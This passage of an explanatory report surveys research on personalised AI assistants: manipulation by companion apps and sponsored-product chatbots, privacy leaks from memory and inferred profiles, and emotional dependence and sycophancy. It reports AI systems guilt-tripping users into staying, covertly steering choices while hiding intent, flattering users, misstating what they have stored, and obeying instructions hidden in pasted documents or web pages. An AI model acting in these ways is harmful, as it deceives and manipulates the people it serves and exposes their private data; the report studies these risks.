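A company may also earn more when its users stay longer or buy a particular product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye, for instance with "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six platforms, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the companion,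 some pressed the user to answer a question, and some ignored the goodbye.

These tactics fit the definition of manipulation better than most of what the political experiments measured, because a companion that claims to be hurt gives its user no reason to stay except guilt. It is not clear from the replies whether a company asked for this behaviour or the model learned it in training.

A study of advertising provides stronger evidence of an effect on people's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from the catalogue. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each person named as promoted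 that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
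| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

By chance alone, users would choose sponsored options 20% of the time. Displaying these options prominently had little effect, but persuasion by the chatbot roughly tripled the share of users who chose them, with no significant difference between the five models. When the chatbot hid its intent, its success rate fell by a third but remained far higher than the search page's. Labelling the sponsored options reduced the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

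People mostly stood by their choices. About a third in every condition preferred the book to a dollar in cash, and after Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, this share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The harm was also slight, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse than the others, whereas real sponsors pay for promotion whether or not their product suits the customer.

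The difference in setting may explain why covert steering worked much better here than in the experiment of Velez and colleagues. People shopping for a book have already asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot does not have to wait for a chance to steer them. Most also have no firm preference among several unfamiliar books. Personalised assistants are built to handle such requests, so everyday choices are a more likely target for manipulation than political convictions.

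Composition would make such steering easy to add. A company could train one preference model that favours a sponsor's products and give it a small weight in every user's combination. Ana would still get short vegetarian recipes, but they would specify a certain brand of lentils more often. None of the models would write anything harmful, so tests of single answers would find nothing wrong. The risk arises because someone other than Ana can influence the weights.

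The OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns*, published on its website that tracks AI incidents, classes highly personalised persuasion as a hazard but notes that the articles it draws on report no concrete case of harm. This is weak reassurance, because people can't report manipulation they don't notice. When the chatbot hid its intent in the book experiment, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias.

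### Does a shared model manipulate people too?

Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, replies that making everyone use a system built for the majority also manipulates them, by making them alike. She cites a finding that essays taking a neutral position on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after prolonged use of language models. Since every model influences its users somehow, she sees the question as how to influence them responsibly.

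The reply is right that a company that declines to personalise still influences its users, so the added risk of a personalised assistant is the difference between its influence and that of an unpersonalised one. But the reply uses the word "manipulation" too broadly. A shared model that gives everyone the same bland answer may narrow public debate without bypassing anyone's ability to reason. The finding about essays also doesn't establish that models write neutrally because training averaged people's preferences. The cause may instead be that developers tell them to be even-handed.

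Influence is also easier to expose when it is the same for everyone. If a model gives all its users the same slanted answer about a tax, any journalist who asks the question can see and report the slant. A slant that appears only in some users' conversations may never reach anyone who would recognise it.

Personalisation also does not prevent people from making the same choice when all their assistants serve a single interest. A seller could use a different argument with each user to sell them all the same brand of lentils.

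Gârbacea concedes much of this. She warns that personalised systems could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions and then claim to serve those preferences. She concludes that neither pure averaging nor unlimited personalisation is safe for how people form beliefs. She proposes that users should be able to see and correct their profiles, that systems should show them diverse viewpoints, and that testers should deliberately look for manipulation.

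Visible profiles would help against exploitation that a model learns from feedback, because unusual weights would stand out. They would help less against a sponsor, whose preferences are not part of the user's profile, and the book experiment gives little reason to think disclosure alone would help much. For systems that combine preference models, a regulator could require the company to list every model and who chose its weight, and could forbid any model that serves a third party.

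## What does personalisation do to privacy?

An assistant needs information about its users to adapt to them, and they knowingly supply only part of it. The assistant can infer more from how they write and which answers they choose. It may then store this information, bring it up in the wrong setting or pass it to someone else. The disputed impact statement cites the lack of new data as a reason to expect no new risks. That is fair for training, but a combination that adapts to a person also needs that person's weights, which are data.

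### Inferring traits from ordinary text

Language models could guess personal traits from what people write before assistants had memory. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from real Reddit users, and its first guess at attributes such as location, age or income was right about 85% of the time. A filter that removes names and addresses would miss some of the clues a model can use. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

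Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects. The profile covers the researcher's knowledge, working methods, writing style, audience and opinions. While checking profiles of simulated users, based on real computer science papers, they found one in which the system had interpreted awkward phrasing as a sign of a "potential non-native English writing background". The system wasn't instructed to look for nationality or first language, but describing the user's writing style led it to make this inference. This was a single case, and nothing similar came up with the 21 researchers they interviewed.

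An inference about a person can be consistent with the text it is drawn from and still be wrong. In an automatic check, 97% of the best model's inferences were consistent with the papers cited to support them. Yet in interviews, researchers rejected some of the statements in their profiles, 18% of them because they described only some of the researcher's papers.

Any capable base model can already make such inferences from a single conversation. Personalisation gives a company a reason to make them about every user and keep the results.

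### What five weights reveal

Drift fits weights to 50 to 100 of a user's choices. Kim and colleagues designed it to capture preferences that people struggle to put into words, so the combination of weights in Ana's profile could reveal things she never decided to disclose. Drift's 41 attributes include "concise" and "formal", but also "Eastern", "collectivist", "pessimistic", "conspiracy" and "eco-friendly".

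Suppose Drift used only five attributes and produced the following profile for Ana. The numbers are invented. Each difference compares the answers she chose with those she rejected, and rescaling turns it into a weight.

| Attribute | Difference | Weight | What an onlooker might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy words | +1.2 | 0.65 | She has little education or reads in a second language |
| Concise | +0.9 | 0.49 | She is short of time |
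| Eastern cultures | +0.8 | 0.43 | Her family comes from Asia |
| Empathetic | +0.6 | 0.32 | She is going through a difficult period |
| Internet slang | −0.4 | −0.22 | She is not very young |

None of these conclusions is reliable on its own, but combining weak clues can make a guess more reliable. Suppose 20% of users grew up speaking a language other than English, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Suppose also that a high weight on easy words is twice as common among them as among other users, a high weight on Eastern cultures three times as common, and a dislike of slang 1.5 times as common. If the clues are independent, the odds for Ana become 1/4 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9/4, a probability of 69%. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. The guess could also be wrong, since Ana may want easy words only because she reads the answers after a night shift.

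Kim and colleagues did not measure how well the weights predict personal traits, and they say their analysis of how attributes relate to real users is limited. PRISM would allow a small test, since it records participants' age, religion and marital status alongside their choices, but the experiments used only the six participants who made more than 50 choices each.

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its method describes each user with a set of weighted guesses in plain language, such as a preference for cautious wording. The paper compared profiles of 50 PRISM participants with the participants' survey answers about how a model should communicate, and a language model rated the match at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The method used the participants' questions as well as their choices, and a vague profile would earn some points just because it didn't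 contradict the survey answers. The result suggests that an assistant can work out tastes that users would recognise as their own, but it doesn't show how much the profiles reveal about religion or health.

A longer list of weights could also work as a fingerprint. If each weight were high, neutral or low, 21 independent attributes would allow 3²¹ patterns, or about 10.5 billion, more than the number of people alive. This count overstates the danger because attributes overlap and weights fitted to a few dozen choices are noisy. Still, a company with weights from two services could try to match users across them.

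Weights can also show how someone is changing. Kim and colleagues list real-time tracking of preferences as one of Drift's practical benefits. A company could use the same feature to notice that Ana's weight on "pessimistic" has risen since last month.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Weights stored under Ana's account fit that definition.

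Tuning a small set of parameters for each user produces a profile that is harder to read but still not anonymous. Anyone who has Ana's parameters and the base model can compute density ratios for any two texts and see which one her tuning favours. For example, they could compare a sympathetic answer about a political party with a hostile one, even if Ana has never discussed politics with the assistant. The result would be unreliable on topics far from her data, but they could test any topic, whereas Drift's weights cover only the attributes on its list.

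A system that stores Ana's weights adds a privacy risk to the models it combines, which contain nothing about her. The risk is probably lower than with an assistant that remembers her conversations, because nobody can learn an address or a diagnosis from a weight of 0.43.

### What assistants store

Commercial assistants store much more than model weights. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five of them in June and July 2026, using free accounts and two invented people with 83 personal facts each. The invented people mentioned these facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. Most of the facts had unusual values, which an assistant would be unlikely to produce by chance.

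Afterwards, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history but kept the assistants' saved memory. They checked the page where users can view that memory, if the assistant had one, and asked the assistant directly about each fact. Then they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Facts shown on the memory page | Facts revealed under direct questions | Answers revealing a fact, memory kept | Answers revealing a fact, memory deleted |
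|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The first two columns count facts that appeared at least once. The last two give the share of all answers that revealed the fact, which is lower because an assistant often revealed a fact in one attempt but not in another.

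On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page did. Someone who checks that page may therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant has kept nothing about their health. Asking the assistant isn't reliable either. When asked directly, Copilot replied that it didn't have the user's date of birth, but a different kind of prompt revealed it.

The results after deletion are harder to interpret. Some facts, such as relationship status, have few possible values, so an assistant that makes up an answer will sometimes be right. But ChatGPT also reproduced a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a US work visa, which it is unlikely to have guessed. Some companies may also take longer than 48 hours to delete data. Copilot's figure is unstable, since it fell to 2% in a second set of accounts, while ChatGPT's stayed at 28%.

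In that second set, the invented people pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of facts with any sign of storage rose from 40% to 65% in Copilot and from 31% to 47% in Claude. Claude had previously stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but now stored half of them. An assistant that cannot tell its user's instructions from words in a pasted document may store information that the user only wanted it to summarise or rewrite.

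### True facts in the wrong setting

Ana may be happy for her doctor, but not her landlord, to know about an illness. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, not simply on whether it is secret.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants respect such limits. Models were given about 147 memories for each of ten invented users and asked to write messages, for instance to a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled which facts were necessary and which were inappropriate for each message, while imitating people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The test counted only the cases where all three agreed.

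The main measure is the share of facts about a user that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote the message for each of the 40 tasks five times, the share rose to 25.1%.

Small risks can add up over many messages. If a fact has a probability p of leaking in each message, its chance of leaking at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 9.6% over 40 messages, p is about 0.25%, and the chance over 200 messages would be about 40%. The measured share was lower, so the leaks must be concentrated in certain facts and tasks. A developer who finds those facts and tasks could prevent many leaks, but a test with one message per user would find almost none of the leaks.

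Most errors were in choosing which details to include. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14% of the financial facts it should have left out. Other errors involved unrelated facts. A message to a landlord about a lease mentioned the suspension of the tenant's nursing licence, and a description of symptoms for an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus.

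Of the eight models, GPT-4o revealed the smallest share of facts inappropriately (15%), but it also included the smallest share of necessary facts (44%). GPT-5 included 57% of the necessary facts, as did other models that leaked more. These models are now old. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, the *CIMemories* results are also hard to reproduce because a large part of the published dataset has empty labels.

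Other tests have found similar failures. *CI-Work* simulated office tasks and found violation rates between 16% and 51%. More useful assistants often had higher violation rates. Pulipaka and colleagues measured distorted answers rather than disclosure to others. They found the highest failure rate, 61%, when memories about education and formative experiences influenced answers about health.

Training that has nothing to do with privacy can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model tuned to be more helpful may start revealing sensitive memories unasked, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers tune the preference models used in composition for traits like helpfulness and seldom test them for discretion, so a combination that favours such a model could disclose more of what is in the prompt.

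### Who else can obtain the information?

An assistant that can act for its user can also send the user's secrets to other people. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send emails, using prompts meant to draw out stored facts. The emails revealed the targeted fact 32% of the time, although it appeared nowhere in the current conversation. Of the 83 facts, 59 reached the recipient at least once, including a miscarriage and heavy drinking. Gemini protected identifiers such as passport numbers much better. The prompts were not typical, so the 32% rate does not apply to everyday email, but someone could hide similar instructions in a document or web page that the assistant reads.

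Colleagues and family members may share an assistant. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems with several users. Assistants with no memory delivered 59% of the necessary information, and those with both private memories and a shared store delivered 66%. But the rate at which information became visible to the wrong people was 11% with no memory, 10% with private memories alone, and 37% with private memories and a shared store.

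Even without a shared store, an assistant may reveal one person's information to another. *MemArena* (2026) tested memory assistants that run on a person's own device by having other people ask for protected facts. About 23% of the 5,475 answers disclosed the fact. Of the answers that did not, only 0.7% were refusals and 72% amounted to "I don't know". So when a fact stayed private, it was usually because the assistant failed to find it, and a better memory could make these assistants less safe.

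The company and anyone who breaks into its systems can also obtain the data. Companion apps are especially worrying because people tell them intimate things. According to the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned, a September 2024 breach at Muah.ai, a site offering AI girlfriends, exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts, many of them sexual. A prompt that would be harmless in an anonymous collection can seriously harm the person who wrote it if it is linked to their work email address.

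In April 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that the app did not check users' ages even though Luka said it excluded minors. The decision concerned basic duties that apply to any online service and did not settle how the law should treat a profile that a model has inferred.

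### What the remedies cost

Showing users their profile lets them correct mistakes. The research assistant built by Balepur and colleagues cites a passage for every inference and lets the user edit or disable each one. Careful checking takes time, though, and few people would spend that time on an assistant that suggests dinner. In 90-minute interviews, participants spent about 45 minutes on their profiles while explaining their reasoning aloud, and one got no further than the profile.

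Inspecting a memory page also helps only if the page shows everything that can influence an answer, and the pages that Jarin and colleagues tested did not. Composition has an advantage here because a list of 41 weights is short and complete, and deleting it removes the profile, provided the service hasn't also kept the choices the weights were based on.

The software doesn't need to keep Ana's individual choices. Drift works with running totals, so the software can add each new choice to the totals and then discard it. The drawback is that Ana could reset the whole profile but not remove the effect of one embarrassing choice.

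Deleting a fact is harder when other records contain traces of it. *GateMem* (2026) describes assistants that used older records to reconstruct or confirm a deleted fact. To prevent this, a service has to remove the conversations and summaries that the assistant could use to work out the fact, and it may lose other useful memories with them.

Developers can collect less data without losing much accuracy. Drift's predictions improved little after about 100 choices, and cutting the attributes from 40 to 10 reduced accuracy only modestly, though somewhat more for real users than for invented ones. A developer could probably drop "Eastern" and "conspiracy" without making the model much worse for most people. But Kim and colleagues kept the most informative attributes, not the least sensitive ones, so the effect of dropping sensitive attributes is unknown. Harmless attributes can also act as proxies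 for sensitive ones, as "easy words" does in Ana's profile.

Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in the assistant's memory fixed and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts in the messages stayed the same, so the extra memories brought no benefit. But a fact that is useless for one task may be essential for another, and the assistant has to choose what to store before it receives those tasks.

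Telling a model to be discreet lowers the quality of its answers. With stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. Reasoning before answering worked better in a comparison of two versions of a smaller model, Qwen-3 30B. The version that reasoned first committed fewer privacy violations and included almost as many necessary facts. However, reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive.

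*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes the stronger protection of giving the model a memory only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to see it. The model cannot disclose a fact it never receives, but the rule would also block facts that Ana would gladly share, unless she or the developer has specified who may see what. The rule also would not stop her assistant from disclosing too much in a letter to her landlord, because Ana is the only other person in the conversation when the assistant writes it.

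Storing the profile on the user's device keeps it out of a company's database, but the company still receives parts of it if the device sends the relevant memories to the company's model with each question. Running the whole model on the device avoids this, but the model has to be smaller and less capable.

Composition allows a compromise in which Ana's phone keeps her weights and the company runs the large model. Drift's scoring model can have as few as a billion parameters, small enough to run on a recent phone, so the phone could work out her weights itself. It could also apply them, if the company sent it the large model's scores for the next token and the phone selected the token. The company would still see the conversation, and exchanging scores for every token would be slow. Kim and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

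An assistant might instead predict what its user would want kept private. *PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this idea against the answers of 1,000 real people to questions about sharing data. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched a person's answer 40.4% of the time, even when given information about that person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. That is about twice the 20% expected from random guessing on a five-point scale, and some of the errors were near misses. But people's stated attitudes often differed from their choices, and the models did worst with experienced chatbot users, who are likely to have the most data at stake.

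It would be safer for an assistant to ask before storing personal information. Jarin and colleagues recommend that assistants tell users when they store something and get consent for sensitive categories. Constant requests would wear people out and lead them to agree to everything, so an assistant should probably store a preference for short recipes without asking, but ask before storing a diagnosis.

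## Do people become dependent on personalised assistants?

Some people become attached to AI assistants, and a randomised trial has shown that a friendlier manner increases this attachment. There is much less evidence that an assistant's memory of the user increases it.

The question of dependence applies to ordinary assistants as well as companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had sought company or emotional support from an AI in the previous year. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app made for companionship.

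### Attachment, reliance and heavy use

Suppose Ana talks to her assistant for an hour after every night shift. If an outage would distress her, she is emotionally dependent on it. If she no longer trusts her own decisions until the assistant has approved them, she relies on its judgement. But she may simply enjoy the hour, sleep well and see her friends as often as before, in which case her use is heavy but does no harm.

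Researchers measure emotional dependence mainly with questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5 that covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end of the study, they also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant.

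Reliance was assessed by asking whether people acted on the assistant's advice or wanted to talk to it between sessions about problems. A more demanding test is whether the advice changes a person's own judgement.

Heavy use is easy to measure in minutes, but this does not show whether it is harmful, so Fang and colleagues added a scale for problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences, and asked about loneliness and contact with other people. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

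### What people reward in a first conversation

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personal tuning on real people. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries, two years after they had rated answers for the PRISM dataset. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the second was the same model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, the third was tuned to the individual, and the fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

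Like composition, the individually tuned model represents each user by a set of weights on components that all users share, but it learns the components and the weights together in training.

| Model | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
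| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and tailoring to the individual added only 1.5 points. The poor result for prompting may not apply to leading assistants, because the prompted models were small and wrote shorter answers, and people preferred longer ones. Each additional 100 characters in the first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

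Tuning also changed how the models behaved. When another language model rated them on scales from 1 to 10, the tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher for specific, concrete content. Relationship-seeking means inviting the user to treat the model as a friend or partner, for example by claiming shared experiences.

People gave higher ratings when any of the three traits was stronger. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the models suggests that specificity contributed about 2.2 points to the ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. This is a rough calculation from correlations, but it suggests that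 a developer could remove the sycophancy and keep most of the increase in ratings.

These trait scores compare tuned models with untuned ones, so they show the effect of training on approval, but not whether tailoring a model to one person makes it more flattering than training it on feedback pooled from many people.

Preference data record what people like within minutes of reading an answer, and training makes models produce more of it. The data don't show whether the person is better off a year later. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this proxy failure, because approval is used as a measure of wellbeing, and a system that maximises approval can end up serving wellbeing less well. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known example.

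Methods that learn weights from a user's choices, such as Drift, have the same weakness. If Ana prefers sympathetic answers after a bad shift, she may get more sympathy on good days too. There is some evidence of such a loop within single conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that when a user became one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic. The model's effect on the user was smaller, at 0.06 points.

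A developer who tests with simulated users could miss this. Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even when GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations, the figure was only 40%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

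The loop also disappeared in the simulation, where the model became slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. This is a problem for much of the research on personalisation, including the main test of Drift, which relied on simulated users.

### A month with a friendlier assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a four-week trial because ratings of a first conversation cannot show what happens later. Every weekday, 2,028 British adults talked to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama for five to ten minutes.

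The researchers varied the assistant's friendliness with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The multiplier ran from −1, which made the assistant cold and formal, to +1, which made it act like a close friend. This multiplier works much like a weight on a preference model for warmth.

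People were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or politics, and to use an assistant that either could or could not see their earlier conversations. The table compares friendly versions with cold ones, and assistants that had memory with those that did not. All differences are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Friendly compared with cold | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
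| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | No significant effect |
| Felt more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

People with a friendly assistant were also more attached to it. They scored 6.0 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10.3 points higher on feeling understood, 2.7 points higher on reliance and 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future.

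Meanwhile, the appeal of friendliness faded from the first session, when people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, to the twentieth, when they found them 4 points more engaging. A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal almost threefold.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues see a warning sign when someone wants an experience more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern over the month. There was one additional case for every 23 people who had a friendly assistant rather than a cold one. There was one additional case for every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a friendly assistant, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

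This pattern means only that a person's sadness at the end of conversations rose during the month while their ratings of the assistant fell, which is far from a diagnosis of addiction. The average rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. The comparison is also with deliberately cold models, so an ordinary assistant would show a smaller difference.

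Attachment peaked at a multiplier of about 0.5, not at the highest one tested, and an assistant that acted too much like a close friend put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if it had a multiplier of 0.28, so making such a model somewhat friendlier would bring it closer to the peak.

The trial found no detectable benefit or harm on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on a measure of loneliness and social contact. People felt slightly better (by 2.5 points) straight after talking to a friendly assistant, but this advantage shrank over the month.

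Surprisingly, giving the assistant access to past conversations mostly had no effect on the outcomes, even though people noticed the difference. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100 with that access and 33 without. One reason may be that friendliness feels personal. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

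The effect of memory could grow with longer use, because a year of daily conversations gives an assistant much more to remember than four weeks of short ones. But on present evidence, weighting warmth heavily is more likely to create attachment than storing many facts about the user. This counts against the broadest reading of the disputed impact statement, because a system could combine harmless models, store nothing personal and write nothing objectionable, and still leave people more attached to it after a month. How much of this risk comes from personalisation depends on how friendly the base model already was.

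### Voice, topics and time spent

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, also ran a four-week trial, in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

At the same amount of daily use, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice ended up less dependent than those who typed, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also less lonely, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These effects are tiny, and they go against the expectation that a more human-sounding chatbot creates more dependence. The effects weakened or reversed among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

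People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice (0.03 points) but slightly less dependent (0.06 points). In a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with political ones. The two findings seem to conflict, but the trial defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the assistant and acting on its advice, and people who talk about politics have fewer personal problems to bring back.

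The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people. Participants were not assigned to spend more or less time, so this correlation does not show that the time caused the harm. Most participants were also far from dependent, with an average dependence score of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

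The same trial offers only weak evidence of a benefit. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness in the short term, which can matter to someone who has nobody to call. Dohnány and colleagues mention users who reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

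### Advice that takes the user's side

A person can rely on an assistant's judgement without feeling attached to it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

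Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of it. On scales from 1 to 7, people who used the approving version felt 1.04 points more in the right than those who used the other, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

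In the other experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, with willingness to make amends 21% to 28% lower, compared with 10% lower in the live conversations. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no difference to these judgements, and neither did whether people believed a human or an AI had written it.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is limited to people's trust and their intentions to return after one conversation. Nobody tracked whether they did return.

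Still, the results show how a system that learns from users' approval can learn to be sycophantic. People rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and some described the chatbot as "objective". If Ana asks about a quarrel with her sister, she may prefer the answer that keeps the quarrel going. A personal profile could make this more likely, since neutrality fell sharply in PRISK when models knew the user's opinion. But Cheng and colleagues did not vary what the chatbot knew about the user.

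### Does the distress come first?

Lonely people have more reason than others to talk to a chatbot, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness. This could produce a strong correlation between the two even if chatbots harmed nobody. Suppose that 20% of people are lonely, and that 40% of lonely people and 10% of everyone else become heavy users. Half of heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 14% of light users.

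Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this cannot account for changes during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. *Chatbot Companionship* found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but it does not establish which caused which. People may withdraw from others as they use a chatbot more, or they may use it more because their networks were already small.

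The objection is therefore a good explanation for the correlations between heavy use and loneliness. It also fits the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, in which a friendlier assistant did not make people lonelier. But it cannot explain the rise in attachment in that trial or the changed judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because the participants did not choose which assistant they got.

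Even if distress always came before heavy use, developers would still have reason for concern, because the heaviest users of a product would often be the people least able to cope with its faults. An average over the general population could then hide serious harm to a few of them.

### People in crisis and minors

The evidence about people in a mental health crisis is mostly clinical and anecdotal, because no trial can deliberately expose them to a chatbot that might make them worse. Dohnány and colleagues include two clinicians who have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose beliefs seemed to grow stronger through chatbot use. They suggest a loop in which the user expresses a paranoid belief, the chatbot adapts to it and partly confirms it, and the user returns with more conviction. The chatbot responds to everything said earlier in the conversation, so the belief becomes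 part of what it adapts to. An assistant with memory could also carry the belief into the next conversation.

To test the idea, they ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a user with some degree of paranoia. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This result may not hold for real users, because simulated users in *PRISM-X* produced different feedback from real ones. The clinical reports cannot establish cause, since a person who is becoming psychotic may talk obsessively to a chatbot because of the illness.

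Filters that look for explicit talk of suicide would miss a belief that grows a little with each reply. Dohnány and colleagues also point out that safety tests tend to use short simulated conversations, while real ones can go on for days.

The trials described above recruited adults, so the public evidence about minors comes largely from court cases. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

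Garcia's case did not go to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four others on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a review of court records up to 25 October 2026, lists the settled cases as dismissed and concludes that no court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

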